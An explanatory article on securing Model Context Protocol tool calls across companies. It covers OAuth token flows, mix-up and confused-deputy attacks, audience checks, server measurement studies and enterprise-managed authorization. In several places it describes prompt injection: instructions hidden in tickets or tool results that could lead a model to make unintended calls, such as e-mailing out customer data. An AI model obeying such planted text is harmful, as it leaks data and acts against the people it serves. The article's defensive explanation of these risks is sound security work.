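# Security and audit of Model Context Protocol tool calls between companies

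## The Model Context Protocol and the companies behind one tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to read data from other software and take actions in it. A language model on its own only produces text, so the application around it needs a connection to another system to look up a support ticket or send an e-mail. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for each system. MCP replaces those connectors with one message format. The application and the system often belong to different companies, so a single request can pass between organisations that don't share staff or logs.

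Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP on 25 November 2024 with *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it there. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the project to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technical direction, as the Model Context Protocol project (2025) explained when it announced the move. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, maintainers serve as individuals and companies have no seats. The donation gave the project a neutral formal home, but the final say on the specification still rests with the two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky of Anthropic, whose appointment the project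 announced in April 2026.

Use has grown quickly. The project counted 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits in December 2025 and close to half a billion by its July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These counts include automated rebuilds, so they overstate the number of people involved, but the upward trend is clear.

### The parts of a call

The application that a person or company uses is the *host*. It contains or connects to an AI model and runs one or more *clients*, which send requests to servers. A *server* is a program that offers tools through MCP, and each client communicates with exactly one server. For every tool, the server publishes a *tool definition* containing a name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the arguments. The model reads the definition to decide whether the tool fits the task. After a call, the server returns a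 *tool result*, which the model also reads.

When a server holds private data, an *authorization server* checks who is asking and what the person has approved. It then issues an *access token*, a credential that the client attaches to each request to show what access it has. The token does not prevent *prompt injection*, which is text that somebody places in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, as text. The model reads both tool definitions and tool results, and in a call between companies both come from outside the company using the model.

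Suppose a pump manufacturer gives its service staff an AI assistant, and an employee asks it to read ticket 48213 and email the customer a reply. A ticketing company stores the manufacturer's tickets, an email company handles its mail, and each runs an MCP server. The manufacturer is the calling company, and the other two are tool providers. The manufacturer has put a *gateway* between its MCP clients and the two servers, an intermediary that can inspect, change, block or record calls. A fourth company supplies the assistant's model and runs it on its own machines.

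### What the messages contain

The assistant first needs to learn what the ticketing server offers. Under the current version of the specification, 2026-07-28, the client asks with a `tools/list` request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/list

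{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/list",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

This is an ordinary web request. The lines at the top are HTTP headers, and the body follows JSON-RPC, a simple convention for calling a named procedure on another machine. The server replies with a list of tool definitions, one of which might look like this:

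```json
{
  "name": "get_ticket",
  "description": "Return the text and history of one support ticket",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "ticket_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["ticket_id"]
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the tool list to vary with the authorization on the request, so an employee whose token covers only reading may never see a tool for deleting tickets. The reply also carries two caching hints. `ttlMs` gives how many milliseconds the client may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` indicates whether different users may share a stored copy, as Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains. In the specification's example, the list stays fresh for 300,000 milliseconds, so a client can use a tool definition for five minutes without requesting the list again.

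The host puts the definitions in front of the model, the model picks `get_ticket`, and the client sends the call:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_ticket

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
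    "name": "get_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket_id": "48213" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "PumpServiceAssistant",
        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

Three of the headers repeat the protocol version, method and tool name already in the body. They are repeated for the equipment between the client and the server, such as load balancers and gateways. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the method and name headers, this equipment previously had to parse the whole body to find out which tool a request was for. Because the two copies of a value could differ, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject any request whose headers and body don't match.

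The `arguments` field holds the model's input to the tool, here a ticket number. The `_meta` field holds information about the request itself. It must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities (the optional features the client supports, none in this case), and a server must refuse a request that lacks either. The sample call in the July release announcement has only `clientInfo` in `_meta`, presumably to keep it short, so a developer who copied it would get an error. `_meta` can also carry trace identifiers, which help match log entries from different systems.

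`clientInfo` does not prove who is calling, because any program can give its name as PumpServiceAssistant. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes it, and the matching `serverInfo` in replies, as self-reported and unverified, and warns implementers against using either for security decisions. The ticketing company can instead check the token in the `Authorization` header.

If the call succeeds, the server returns a result with the `resultType` "complete" and the ticket's text in a `content` field. It may also include the same information as structured fields and values. Neither provider can tell which form the model will read. The maintainers acknowledge this gap in the latest Model Context Protocol roadmap and plan to close it.

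The second half of the task repeats the pattern with another client, token and company. The model writes a reply, possibly using text from the ticket, and the client sends the e-mail company a `tools/call` request with a recipient, a subject and a body as its arguments. None of the required fields records where an argument's text came from, so the e-mail company can tell only that it has received a well-formed request to send some text to an address.

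### What changed when sessions went away

The previous version of the specification, 2025-11-25, required an opening handshake. The client sent an `initialize` request with its version and capabilities, the server answered with its own, and the client sent a confirmation before it could list or call anything. Granados (2026) compares the old and new exchanges in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* and notes that sessions were optional even then. If a server issued a session ID in its first reply, the client had to attach that ID to everything it sent afterwards. Large services run many copies of the same server, so using sessions meant that either all of a client's requests had to reach the copy that held its session, or all the copies had to share a store of sessions.

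Version 2026-07-28 removed the handshake and the protocol's sessions. Each request now carries its own version, capabilities and credentials, and any copy of the server can answer it. A client can send a `server/discover` request to learn a server's capabilities in advance, or call a tool without doing so.

Operators wanted this mainly for reliability and scale, but it also affects security. The protocol no longer has a session ID that could be stolen. A server that has to remember something between calls returns an identifier, which the specification calls a handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. For example, the e-mail server might return a `draft_id` when the assistant creates a draft and expect the same `draft_id` when the assistant sends it. The maintainers report that this works better than hidden session state, but they give no measurements. Because the model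 sees the handle, the handle can end up in a log or in another tool's arguments. Under the specification's guidance, a handle is only a name, and a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call whether the caller may use that handle. On a server without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it, so it should be hard to guess and should expire.

Servers can also no longer send requests to the client over an open connection, as they could in earlier versions. A server can now ask a question only in response to a call that the client made. If the e-mail server needs the employee to confirm a recipient, it answers the call with the `resultType` "input_required" and attaches the question. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer included.

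Clients and servers built for the 2025-11-25 version can keep using sessions with each other after a newer version is released. The version header on a request shows which rules apply to it.

### Who sees what

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes a typical deployment as having a user, a host, several clients and servers, one or more authorization servers, and further services behind those, with trust relationships that cross organisational boundaries. In the pump manufacturer's case, four companies each handle part of the task.

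| Company | What it sees | What it controls | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (host, clients and gateway) | The whole conversation, and every definition, argument and result | Which servers its staff may use, which calls go through, when a person must confirm | That each tool does what its definition describes, and that the providers look after its data |
| Ticketing company | The token, the ticket number, the client's unverified name | Its tool definitions, its access checks, the content of its results | That the employee wanted this call, and that the assistant will handle the ticket's text with care |
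| E-mail company | The token, the recipient, the subject and the body | Its tool definitions, its access checks, its limits on sending | That the employee meant to send these words to this address |
| Model supplier | Whatever the host gives the model to read, including definitions and results | The model's training and behaviour, and its own retention of data | That the host will check a proposed call before carrying it out |

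Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, the host keeps the full conversation history, and servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This protects the manufacturer because the ticketing company does not learn what the assistant wrote to the customer, and the e-mail company does not get the ticket unless the model puts it in the message. The protection does not cover an outside company that runs the model, because the host has to send that company the ticket's text for the model to read.

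The same separation means that neither provider can judge the task as a whole. Reading a ticket and sending an e-mail are both normal actions, but together they can be good service or a leak of customer data, depending on what the ticket contained and where the e-mail went. Only the manufacturer and the model supplier are in a position to see both calls, and only the manufacturer can stop the second one at its gateway. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but this is a "SHOULD" rather than a "MUST", and a provider cannot check whether anyone reviewed the call.

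The customer who wrote ticket 48213 also matters, although they have no row in the table. They have no token and never use MCP, but the model receives their words in the same stream of text as the employee's request.

### Another company's server, or another company's code

Both providers in the example run *remote* servers, on their own machines. When MCP launched, according to Willison (2024) in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the Claude desktop application started a server as a process on the user's own computer and exchanged messages with it over standard input and output, the plain text channels that programs on one machine use to pass data to each other. Many vendors still publish servers as packages for customers to run on their own computers.

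The two arrangements require different kinds of trust. With a remote server, the manufacturer's data leaves its network and the provider can change the program at any time, but the provider's code never runs on the manufacturer's machines. With a local package, the manufacturer can pin a version and inspect it, and the data can stay inside the network unless the package contacts the vendor's service, as one that reads tickets from the vendor's cloud must. But the code runs inside that network, and unless someone confines it, it can access whatever the account that started it can access.

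MCP's authorization rules cover servers reached over HTTP. A local server that uses standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a key in a settings file. It receives no HTTP headers, and its messages to and from the host do not pass through a network gateway because both run on the same computer.

### The NSA's assessment

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency published guidance on MCP for organisations that use it in sensitive settings. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) finds that the protocol's rapid spread "has outpaced the development of its security model". It mostly criticises what MCP leaves open. Authorization is optional, and many implementations have none. After a user approves a server, the server can often change what it does without new approval. Developers decide what to log, and many log very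 little. The agency concludes that a deployment's security depends on how carefully people build it, because the protocol guarantees so little.

The guidance is based on researchers' demonstrations, disclosed flaws and a reading of the specification. It is not based on a survey and gives no number for "many implementations", so it is better evidence of which failures are possible than of how common they are. For private data, the agency recommends always preferring a local server, which keeps the data away from a remote provider but puts another vendor's code on the caller's machine. This makes the agency's separate advice to sandbox tools, or isolate them from the rest of the system, more important.

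The NSA guidance is also partly out of date, because it discusses some features that have since been removed from the protocol. It cites the 2025-11-25 version of the specification, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers locked the release candidate of the next version on 21 May, the same month the guidance came out. The guidance warns that the protocol does not tie a session to an identity and that an attacker could hijack a session. The new version has no protocol-level sessions, although a stolen token is as useful to a thief as before. Other points in the guidance still apply. The specification still says only that HTTP implementations "SHOULD" follow the authorization rules, and it lets clients and servers agree on their own scheme instead. A server that offers tools must have proper access controls, but they need not be the ones that MCP describes. Anyone who relies on the guidance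 has to check each point against version 2026-07-28.

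## How a client obtains access to another company's server

The sample calls to the ticketing server already carried an access token. When an employee first connects the assistant, it has no token, and the ticketing company has never dealt with this program. MCP uses OAuth 2.1 to get the assistant a token that the server will accept. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password, as when someone approves an app's request to read their calendar. Version 2.1 is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most internet standards.

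The ticketing server must check tokens, but another company can issue them. Suppose a login company runs the authorization server for both the ticketing company and the e-mail company.

Authorization is optional in MCP. The steps in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* apply to servers reached over HTTP, not to local servers that use standard input and output.

### Finding the authorization server

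The client starts by sending its request without a token. The ticketing server refuses, and the refusal contains what the client needs next (values in capitals are placeholders):

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="TICKETING-METADATA-URL",
                         scope="tickets:read"
```

The `scope` value names the permission that the request needs. The address leads to the server's Protected Resource Metadata, a short public document that must list at least one authorization server. If the refusal contains no address, the client tries standard locations on the ticketing server, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) sets out. Neither the client nor the employee has to guess where to ask for access, and guessing is how people end up at fake login pages. This helps only if the employee connected to the right MCP server.

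The client then fetches a second document, this time from the authorization server. This document lists the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens, the features the server supports, and the server's identifier, called the *issuer*. The client must compare the issuer with the identifier it used to look up the document, and discard the document if they differ. Otherwise an attacker could publish a document at its own address and pass it off as the login company's. The client keeps the issuer for a later check.

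During discovery, the client follows addresses supplied by a server it has no reason to trust yet. If the client runs on a company machine, a malicious server can supply addresses inside the company's network, and the client may fetch cloud credentials or disrupt internal services. This attack is called server-side request forgery. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients require encrypted connections, refuse private network addresses (including those reached through a redirect) and send these requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. Clients that run on servers must consider the risk, but the specific protections are only recommended.

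### Identifying the client

The login company now needs to know which program is requesting access, so that it can show the employee a name to approve. If the manufacturer already has an arrangement with the ticketing company, an administrator can register the assistant in advance and give it an identifier, sometimes with a secret. A client with such an identifier should use it.

Usually there is no earlier arrangement, and for that case Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) lists a Client ID Metadata Document as the preferred method. The client's identifier is a web address where its manufacturer publishes a small file. The file contains the client's name and its callback addresses, where the authorization server may send the employee's browser after approval. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the identifier inside matches the address exactly, and rejects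 any callback address that the file doesn't list. This stops a stranger from using the client's identifier to have the employee's approval delivered to the stranger's own website.

The older method is Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client sends its details to a registration address and receives a new identifier. Version 2026-07-28 deprecates it but still allows it for authorization servers that don't support metadata documents. Under the policy in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months. On its blog, the Model Context Protocol project described three problems with the method. Each installation typically gets its own identifier, so an administrator may find hundreds or thousands of records for one application. The registration address also lets strangers write to the authorization server's database,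 and clients can't check whether an old identifier is still valid.

A metadata document proves that somebody controls a domain, but not that the program on the employee's computer is really the assistant. Desktop programs commonly receive the callback on the computer itself, at an address called `localhost`. A malicious program there can present the assistant's public identifier and wait for the callback, and the employee sees the assistant's name on the approval page. The authorization server must show the callback's host name and should add a warning when every callback is local, but the employee still can't tell from these which program is listening.

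Clients also have to keep each authorization server's credentials separate. A client that registered with the login company must store those credentials under that company's issuer and must not use them with any other authorization server. If the ticketing company changes its authorization server, the client has to register again. An identifier based on a metadata document avoids the new registration, because each authorization server fetches the document itself.

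### Getting approval and collecting the token

The client opens the employee's browser at the login company with a request that contains these values:

```text
client_id               ASSISTANT-METADATA-URL
redirect_uri            ASSISTANT-CALLBACK-URL
resource                TICKETING-SERVER-URL
scope                   tickets:read
state                   RANDOM-VALUE
code_challenge          HASH-OF-VERIFIER
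code_challenge_method   S256
```

`resource` names the one MCP server where the client intends to use the token. `state` is a random value that comes back with the answer, so that the client can discard answers to requests it never made. The last two values belong to PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random string, the *verifier*, and keeps it to itself. It sends only the challenge:

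challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is a hash function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. BASE64URL encodes the output in characters that are safe in a web address.

The employee signs in and approves the assistant, unless the employer's own identity provider handles approval centrally. The browser then returns to the callback address with a short-lived authorization code. To get a token, the client sends the login company this code and the verifier, and repeats the `resource` value. The login company hashes the verifier and checks that the result equals the challenge it received earlier. Someone who intercepts the code as it passes through the browser can't redeem it without the verifier.

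Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a client to stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list support for PKCE. If all checks pass, the client receives an access token and may also receive a refresh token. It can later exchange the refresh token for a new access token without asking the employee to sign in again.

### Mix-up attacks and the issuer check

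The client makes one more check before it sends the code anywhere. An assistant deals with many authorization servers over its lifetime, and an attacker may run one of them. In a *mix-up attack*, the honest login company issues a code, but the client believes the code came from the attacker's authorization server and sends it there to redeem it. The attacker can then use the code to access the employee's account.

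PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the attacker both the verifier and the authorization code. The `resource` value doesn't help either if the attacker's server intercepts requests before they reach the honest one.

*RFC 9207*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, counters this attack with a parameter called `iss`. The authorization server adds its issuer to the response that carries the code, and the client compares this character by character with the issuer it recorded during discovery. If the two differ, the client must not send the code to any token address. It also must not act on or display an error message from such a response, since the attacker may have written it.

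Version 2026-07-28 requires the comparison whenever `iss` is present. A client must also reject a response without `iss` if the authorization server's metadata indicates that it will be included. Otherwise, the client proceeds without it, so the check gives no protection when an honest authorization server omits the parameter. Including `iss` is currently only a "SHOULD" for authorization servers, but the maintainers expect to require it in a later version.

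### A token for the wrong server

The client can now repeat its original request with the token attached. The ticketing server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server in particular. The server named in a token is its *audience*. Many authorization servers issue tokens as signed JSON documents, and the one for the ticketing server might contain:

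```json
{
  "iss": "LOGIN-COMPANY-ISSUER",
  "sub": "employee-317",
  "aud": "TICKETING-SERVER-URL",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "exp": 1796500000
}
```

Here `sub` identifies the employee, `aud` is the audience and `exp` is the expiry time. Suppose that a bug in the assistant attaches this token to a request to send an e-mail, or that somebody who copied the token tries it on the e-mail server. The e-mail company trusts the same login company, so the signature is valid. The token hasn't expired, and the employee really does have an e-mail account. But `aud` contains the ticketing server's address, so the e-mail server refuses:

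```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="invalid_token",
                         resource_metadata="EMAIL-METADATA-URL"
```

The e-mail server refuses the request, so no e-mail is sent. The client can use the address in the refusal to request a separate token for the e-mail server. If the e-mail server did not check the token's audience, meaning the server it was issued for, only its scope rules would prevent a client from using a token for reading tickets to access the employee's mailbox.

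Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls audience confusion, where a server accepts a token meant for a different server, the most common exploit in production, but gives no figures. Checking a token's audience depends on the authorization server acting on the `resource` value the client sends, and some authorization servers don't support it. Clients must send the value anyway. If a token names no audience, the server receiving it must confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token.

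Audience checking limits where a token works, but it can't show who is presenting the token. A thief who sends the stolen token to the ticketing server passes the check. The specification therefore also requires that tokens be stored securely, whether by the client or by a gateway on its behalf.

### Servers that call other servers

The ticketing server may depend on another company, for instance one that stores attachments. To fetch an attachment, the ticketing server must act as a new OAuth client and obtain its own token from the storage company's authorization server. The specification forbids the easier approach of forwarding the employee's token, which it calls *token passthrough*.

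Passthrough would work only if the storage company accepted tokens meant for somebody else, and then anyone who stole one from the ticketing server could use it at the storage company too. A client could also go straight to the storage company and avoid the ticketing server's limits and monitoring. In the storage company's log, a request sent by the ticketing server could seem to come from the employee's assistant, which would lead an investigator to the wrong company.

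A server in this position can also become a *confused deputy*, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. According to Model Context Protocol, the attack needs four conditions to hold together:

- The MCP server uses one fixed client identifier with the outside company, whichever MCP client is asking.
- It lets MCP clients register themselves dynamically.
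- The outside company's authorization server remembers an earlier approval in a browser cookie and skips the approval page next time.
- The MCP server doesn't ask for its own approval of each client before sending the user on.

An attacker who registers a client and persuades the user to follow a link can gain access to the user's account without new approval. The outside company sees only the identifier that the user approved earlier, so it cannot tell that a different client is using it.

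The remedy is for the MCP server to show its own approval page first. The page must name the client, list the permissions at the outside company and show where the result will go, and the server must record the decision separately for each client. Banning passthrough would not prevent the attack above, because the MCP server correctly obtains its own token for the outside company and never forwards the client's. Only the separate approval prevents the server from obtaining that token for the wrong client, so Dissanayaka is only partly right to present the ban as the direct defence against confused deputies.

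Such flaws have turned up at large companies. According to AuthZed, the security company Obsidian Security demonstrated a one-click account takeover, using Wix's MCP server as its example. The weakness appears when a server doesn't tie the `state` value to an individual user's session. Obsidian also disclosed a way to bypass the approval step on the MCP server of the payments company Square.

### Asking for wider access

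The assistant's first token covers only `tickets:read`. If the employee later asks the assistant to close a ticket, the server should return a 403 error that names the missing scope, perhaps `tickets:write`. The client then requests a new token from the authorization server, which can ask the employee to approve the added scope. Once the client has the new token, it repeats the call. This process, called *step-up authorization*, limits what a thief can do with a token from an assistant that has only read tickets, and lets both companies log when access expands.

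How well step-up authorization works depends on how the provider defines its scopes. A provider can define a single scope that covers everything, which leaves the client no further scopes to request. The NSA guidance gives an example from GitHub's MCP server, where a user's blanket approval could give tools read and write access to both private and public repositories.

The default behaviour can also undermine the aim of granting little access at first. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. The maintainers argue that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes it will need, and they want providers to list only the minimum. If a provider lists all its scopes instead, clients that follow this default will request them all.

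On a step-up request, the client should ask for the new scope together with all the scopes it requested before. Otherwise, the assistant would lose permission to read tickets when it gained permission to close them. As a side effect, an assistant's access tends to grow with each new kind of task and shrinks only if somebody intervenes, because the flow has no step for giving up unused scopes.

A scope also doesn't specify which tickets the employee may read. The ticketing server has to check its own access rules for that, and the maintainers list relying on the token's scopes alone as a common mistake.

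### How long access lasts

In May 2026, the NSA criticised MCP for relying on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, without rules for refreshing, revoking or reusing them. It wrote that the core specification "does not mandate any requirement for lifecycle management". That was too strong, because the version current at the time, 2025-11-25, already required authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients. The 2026-07-28 version keeps this rule.

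A public client is one that can't keep a secret, such as a program on an employee's own computer. With rotation, each use of a refresh token produces a new one and cancels the old one. If a thief copies a refresh token, either the thief or the real client will eventually present a cancelled token, and the authorization server can treat that as a sign of theft.

The MCP specification states that authorization servers "SHOULD" issue short-lived access tokens, but it doesn't define "short-lived". A server that issued access tokens valid for a year would still comply, and a thief who stole one wouldn't need the refresh token. The specification's list of the standards it builds on doesn't include the OAuth standard for revoking tokens. A calling company therefore can't tell from a provider's support for MCP authorization how quickly access ends after an employee leaves, and has to ask each provider.

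### How the rules have changed

The authorization rules have changed with every version so far:

| Version | Authorization |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No requirements for remote servers |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; Dynamic Client Registration recommended |
| 2025-06-18 | Protected Resource Metadata, the `resource` parameter and audience checks |
| 2025-11-25 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred; Dynamic Client Registration kept as a fallback |
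| 2026-07-28 | Issuer check whenever `iss` is present; stored credentials tied to their issuer; Dynamic Client Registration deprecated |

Dissanayaka describes the latest version as a decisive hardening of security. The project's changelog lists the issuer check and the rule on stored credentials under "minor changes", and Tabata says the version introduces no fundamentally new authorization concepts. Both descriptions are fair. OAuth's designers had already worked out these protections, but the MCP specification previously allowed clients to skip the issuer check. A server built for an early version may lack protections that a reader of the current specification would expect.

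### How many servers require authentication

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched FOFA and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one MCP's opening handshake and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid response. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one that was not an MCP server.

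Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or key, which typically gives individual users no standard way to sign in and approve access.

The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, exposed a company's customer database that was meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

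The percentages are also based on network addresses, so one company can be counted many times. When the researchers later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they discarded 387 as duplicates and found that another 32 required no authentication. The share of companies with open servers could therefore be higher or lower than 40%.

*MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives a newer and higher figure of 53% of 8,774 remote servers without authentication, based on data from a service called AllMCPs. The two samples come from different sources, so the difference doesn't show that the problem got worse between May and December. Repeating the earlier study would also require a new probe, because protocol version 2026-07-28 removed the handshake the earlier probe relied on.

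A server that uses OAuth may still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers, from sign-in to the issuing of a token, and found at least one flaw in every server and 325 flaws in total. Dynamic registration was flawed in 96.6% of the servers, and 85.7% had flaws in PKCE or in the approval page. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account, and their disclosure led to nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

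"Every server" here means only servers that let clients register themselves. The study had to exclude 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may well be better protected. One of the flaw types it counted, a registration address that accepts any callback from an anonymous client, is almost inherent in open registration, so the 96.6% figure partly reflects a method that MCP has since deprecated. The PKCE and approval-page failures are harder to excuse, because the specification already had rules on both.

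In the same study, all 119 servers supported dynamic registration, and 81 of them also connected to another service on the user's behalf. Those 81 met two of the four conditions for a confused deputy attack. The other two, the remembered approval and the missing approval page, vary from service to service.

### One approval, many calls

Even if OAuth is implemented flawlessly, the assistant may later do things the employee didn't mean to approve. The employee consents when access is granted, but as Dissanayaka points out, the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the employee never pictured. In an ordinary web application, the person who clicked "Approve" usually takes the later actions too, but with an agent the model chooses most of the calls.

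Refresh tokens lengthen the time between an employee's approval and the assistant's actions. The new version of MCP explains how clients can request them, and Tabata notes that agents may keep working across several systems long after the user was last involved. Rotation limits how long a copied refresh token stays useful, but it also lets the legitimate assistant continue for weeks without asking the employee again.

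Step-up authorization sends the employee back to the approval page only when a call needs a scope that the token lacks. After the employee approves `tickets:write` to close one ticket, the assistant can close the next fifty without another visit to that page.

The employee may have approved access months before the assistant reads ticket 48213. The ticketing server can confirm that the token is authentic, unexpired, issued for this server and broad enough in scope for the call. These checks would also pass if the model had misinterpreted the employee's request, or if instructions hidden in an earlier ticket had prompted the call.

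## How an employer approves connections centrally

Under the ordinary token flow, each employee approves each server. If the pump manufacturer has 500 employees who all use the same 12 servers, they give 500 × 12 = 6,000 separate approvals. The manufacturer's IT staff take no part in these approvals and may not know about them, because the assistant and each provider connect directly. An employee can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

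Most large companies run an *identity provider*, a system through which staff sign in to work applications and administrators control who can open each one. Parecki (2025), in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, proposed that administrators also use it to control which MCP servers staff can use. The proposal became an optional MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June that the extension was stable.

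With the extension, an administrator enters the 12 servers in one central policy, and employees see no approval pages. A company that gives its accountants and its service staff different access needs more than 12 entries. Somebody also has to tell each provider which identity provider to trust. Notion, for example, asks customers to add the connection in the identity provider Okta and then confirm Okta's address in Notion's settings. With 12 policy entries and one such setting per provider, the manufacturer makes 24 entries instead of 6,000 approvals, and hiring another employee requires no new entries.

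### From sign-in to access token

The extension relies on a short-lived signed document called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) define it in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. The general pattern, which also works outside MCP, is called Cross App Access.

The employee first signs in to the assistant through the manufacturer's identity provider, which decides how strictly to check them. The provider then gives the assistant an *ID token*, a signed statement of who signed in. The token is meant only for the assistant, so the assistant can't use it at the ticketing company.

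When the assistant needs the ticketing server, it sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG. These are the main values in the request:

```text
requested_token_type    urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
subject_token           EMPLOYEE-ID-TOKEN
audience                LOGIN-COMPANY-ISSUER
resource                TICKETING-SERVER-URL
scope                   tickets:read tickets:write
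```

`audience` names the login company's authorization server, and `resource` again names the MCP server.

The manufacturer makes the next decision. Its identity provider compares the request with the rules its administrators wrote, which can depend on the employee's group or role. It can refuse, grant fewer scopes than the assistant asked for, or require the employee to sign in again with a stronger check. Suppose the rules let service staff read tickets but not change them. The identity provider then signs an ID-JAG with these contents:

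```json
{
  "iss": "MANUFACTURER-IDP-ISSUER",
  "sub": "employee-317",
  "aud": "LOGIN-COMPANY-ISSUER",
  "client_id": "ASSISTANT-METADATA-URL",
  "resource": "TICKETING-SERVER-URL",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "jti": "UNIQUE-ID",
  "iat": 1796500000,
  "exp": 1796500300
}
```

This one expires 300 seconds after the identity provider issued it. The assistant presents it to the login company, which verifies the signature and expiry time. The login company also checks that `aud` contains its own issuer and that `client_id` matches the program making the request. It then finds the employee's account and applies the ticketing company's rules.

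If everything passes, the login company issues an ordinary access token, and the assistant uses it to call the ticketing server as before. The provider's side can still refuse or narrow the access. Atlassian describes the customer's approval as permission for a request to be considered, after which Atlassian decides what token to issue. Either company can block a connection, and the employee makes no decisions after signing in.

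### Finding the right customer and the right employee

A tool provider usually serves many customer organisations, or *tenants*, each with its own identity provider. It must accept an assertion only for the tenant that registered the assertion's issuer. Anthropic requires tool providers that support the extension in Claude to compare the whole issuer address. Some issuer addresses that Claude uses differ only in their last part, so a provider that compared just the host name would let one customer's staff into another customer's workspace.

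The provider must then match the employee to an existing account. Atlassian found this hard because the identifier can be an e-mail address, an opaque code or something else, depending on the identity provider. Whoever runs an identity provider can put any e-mail address in an assertion, so a provider that trusts the address alone could let someone into another person's account. For assertions that Claude itself issues, Anthropic tells providers to accept an address only if they have verified it for that user or the customer has proved that it controls the e-mail domain.

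### Who supports it

The flow works only if the identity provider, the client and the provider's authorization server all support it, according to the charter of a Model Context Protocol interest group on the extension. Support is scarcest among identity providers. Okta was the only one at launch, and Slack still lists it as the only one that works for MCP servers in Claude. *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Tabata and Obuchi, 2026) describes experimental support in Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, but Keycloak's maintainers advise against using that support in production. Auth0 offers early access for application developers, according to its article *How to Make Your AI Agent Enterprise-Ready*, but customers still need an identity provider that can issue the assertions.

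Anthropic has a second route in beta, in which Claude signs the assertion itself. The employer then needs no identity provider, but the assertion shows only that the person belongs to the employer's Claude organisation and carries no group information. The tool provider also has to trust Anthropic, rather than the employer's own system, to vouch for the employee.

Anthropic supports the extension in its clients Claude, Claude Code and Cowork. WorkOS reports that Microsoft's code editor VS Code added preview support for it in version 1.123, released on 3 June 2026.

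The seven tool providers on the launch list were Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Slack, Notion and the search company Exa now support it too. Some providers limit which customers can use it. Atlassian calls its version a private beta, and Slack limits it to its Enterprise+ plan. Kilic and gregnr (2026) announced general availability at Supabase only on 24 August, for its Team and Enterprise plans.

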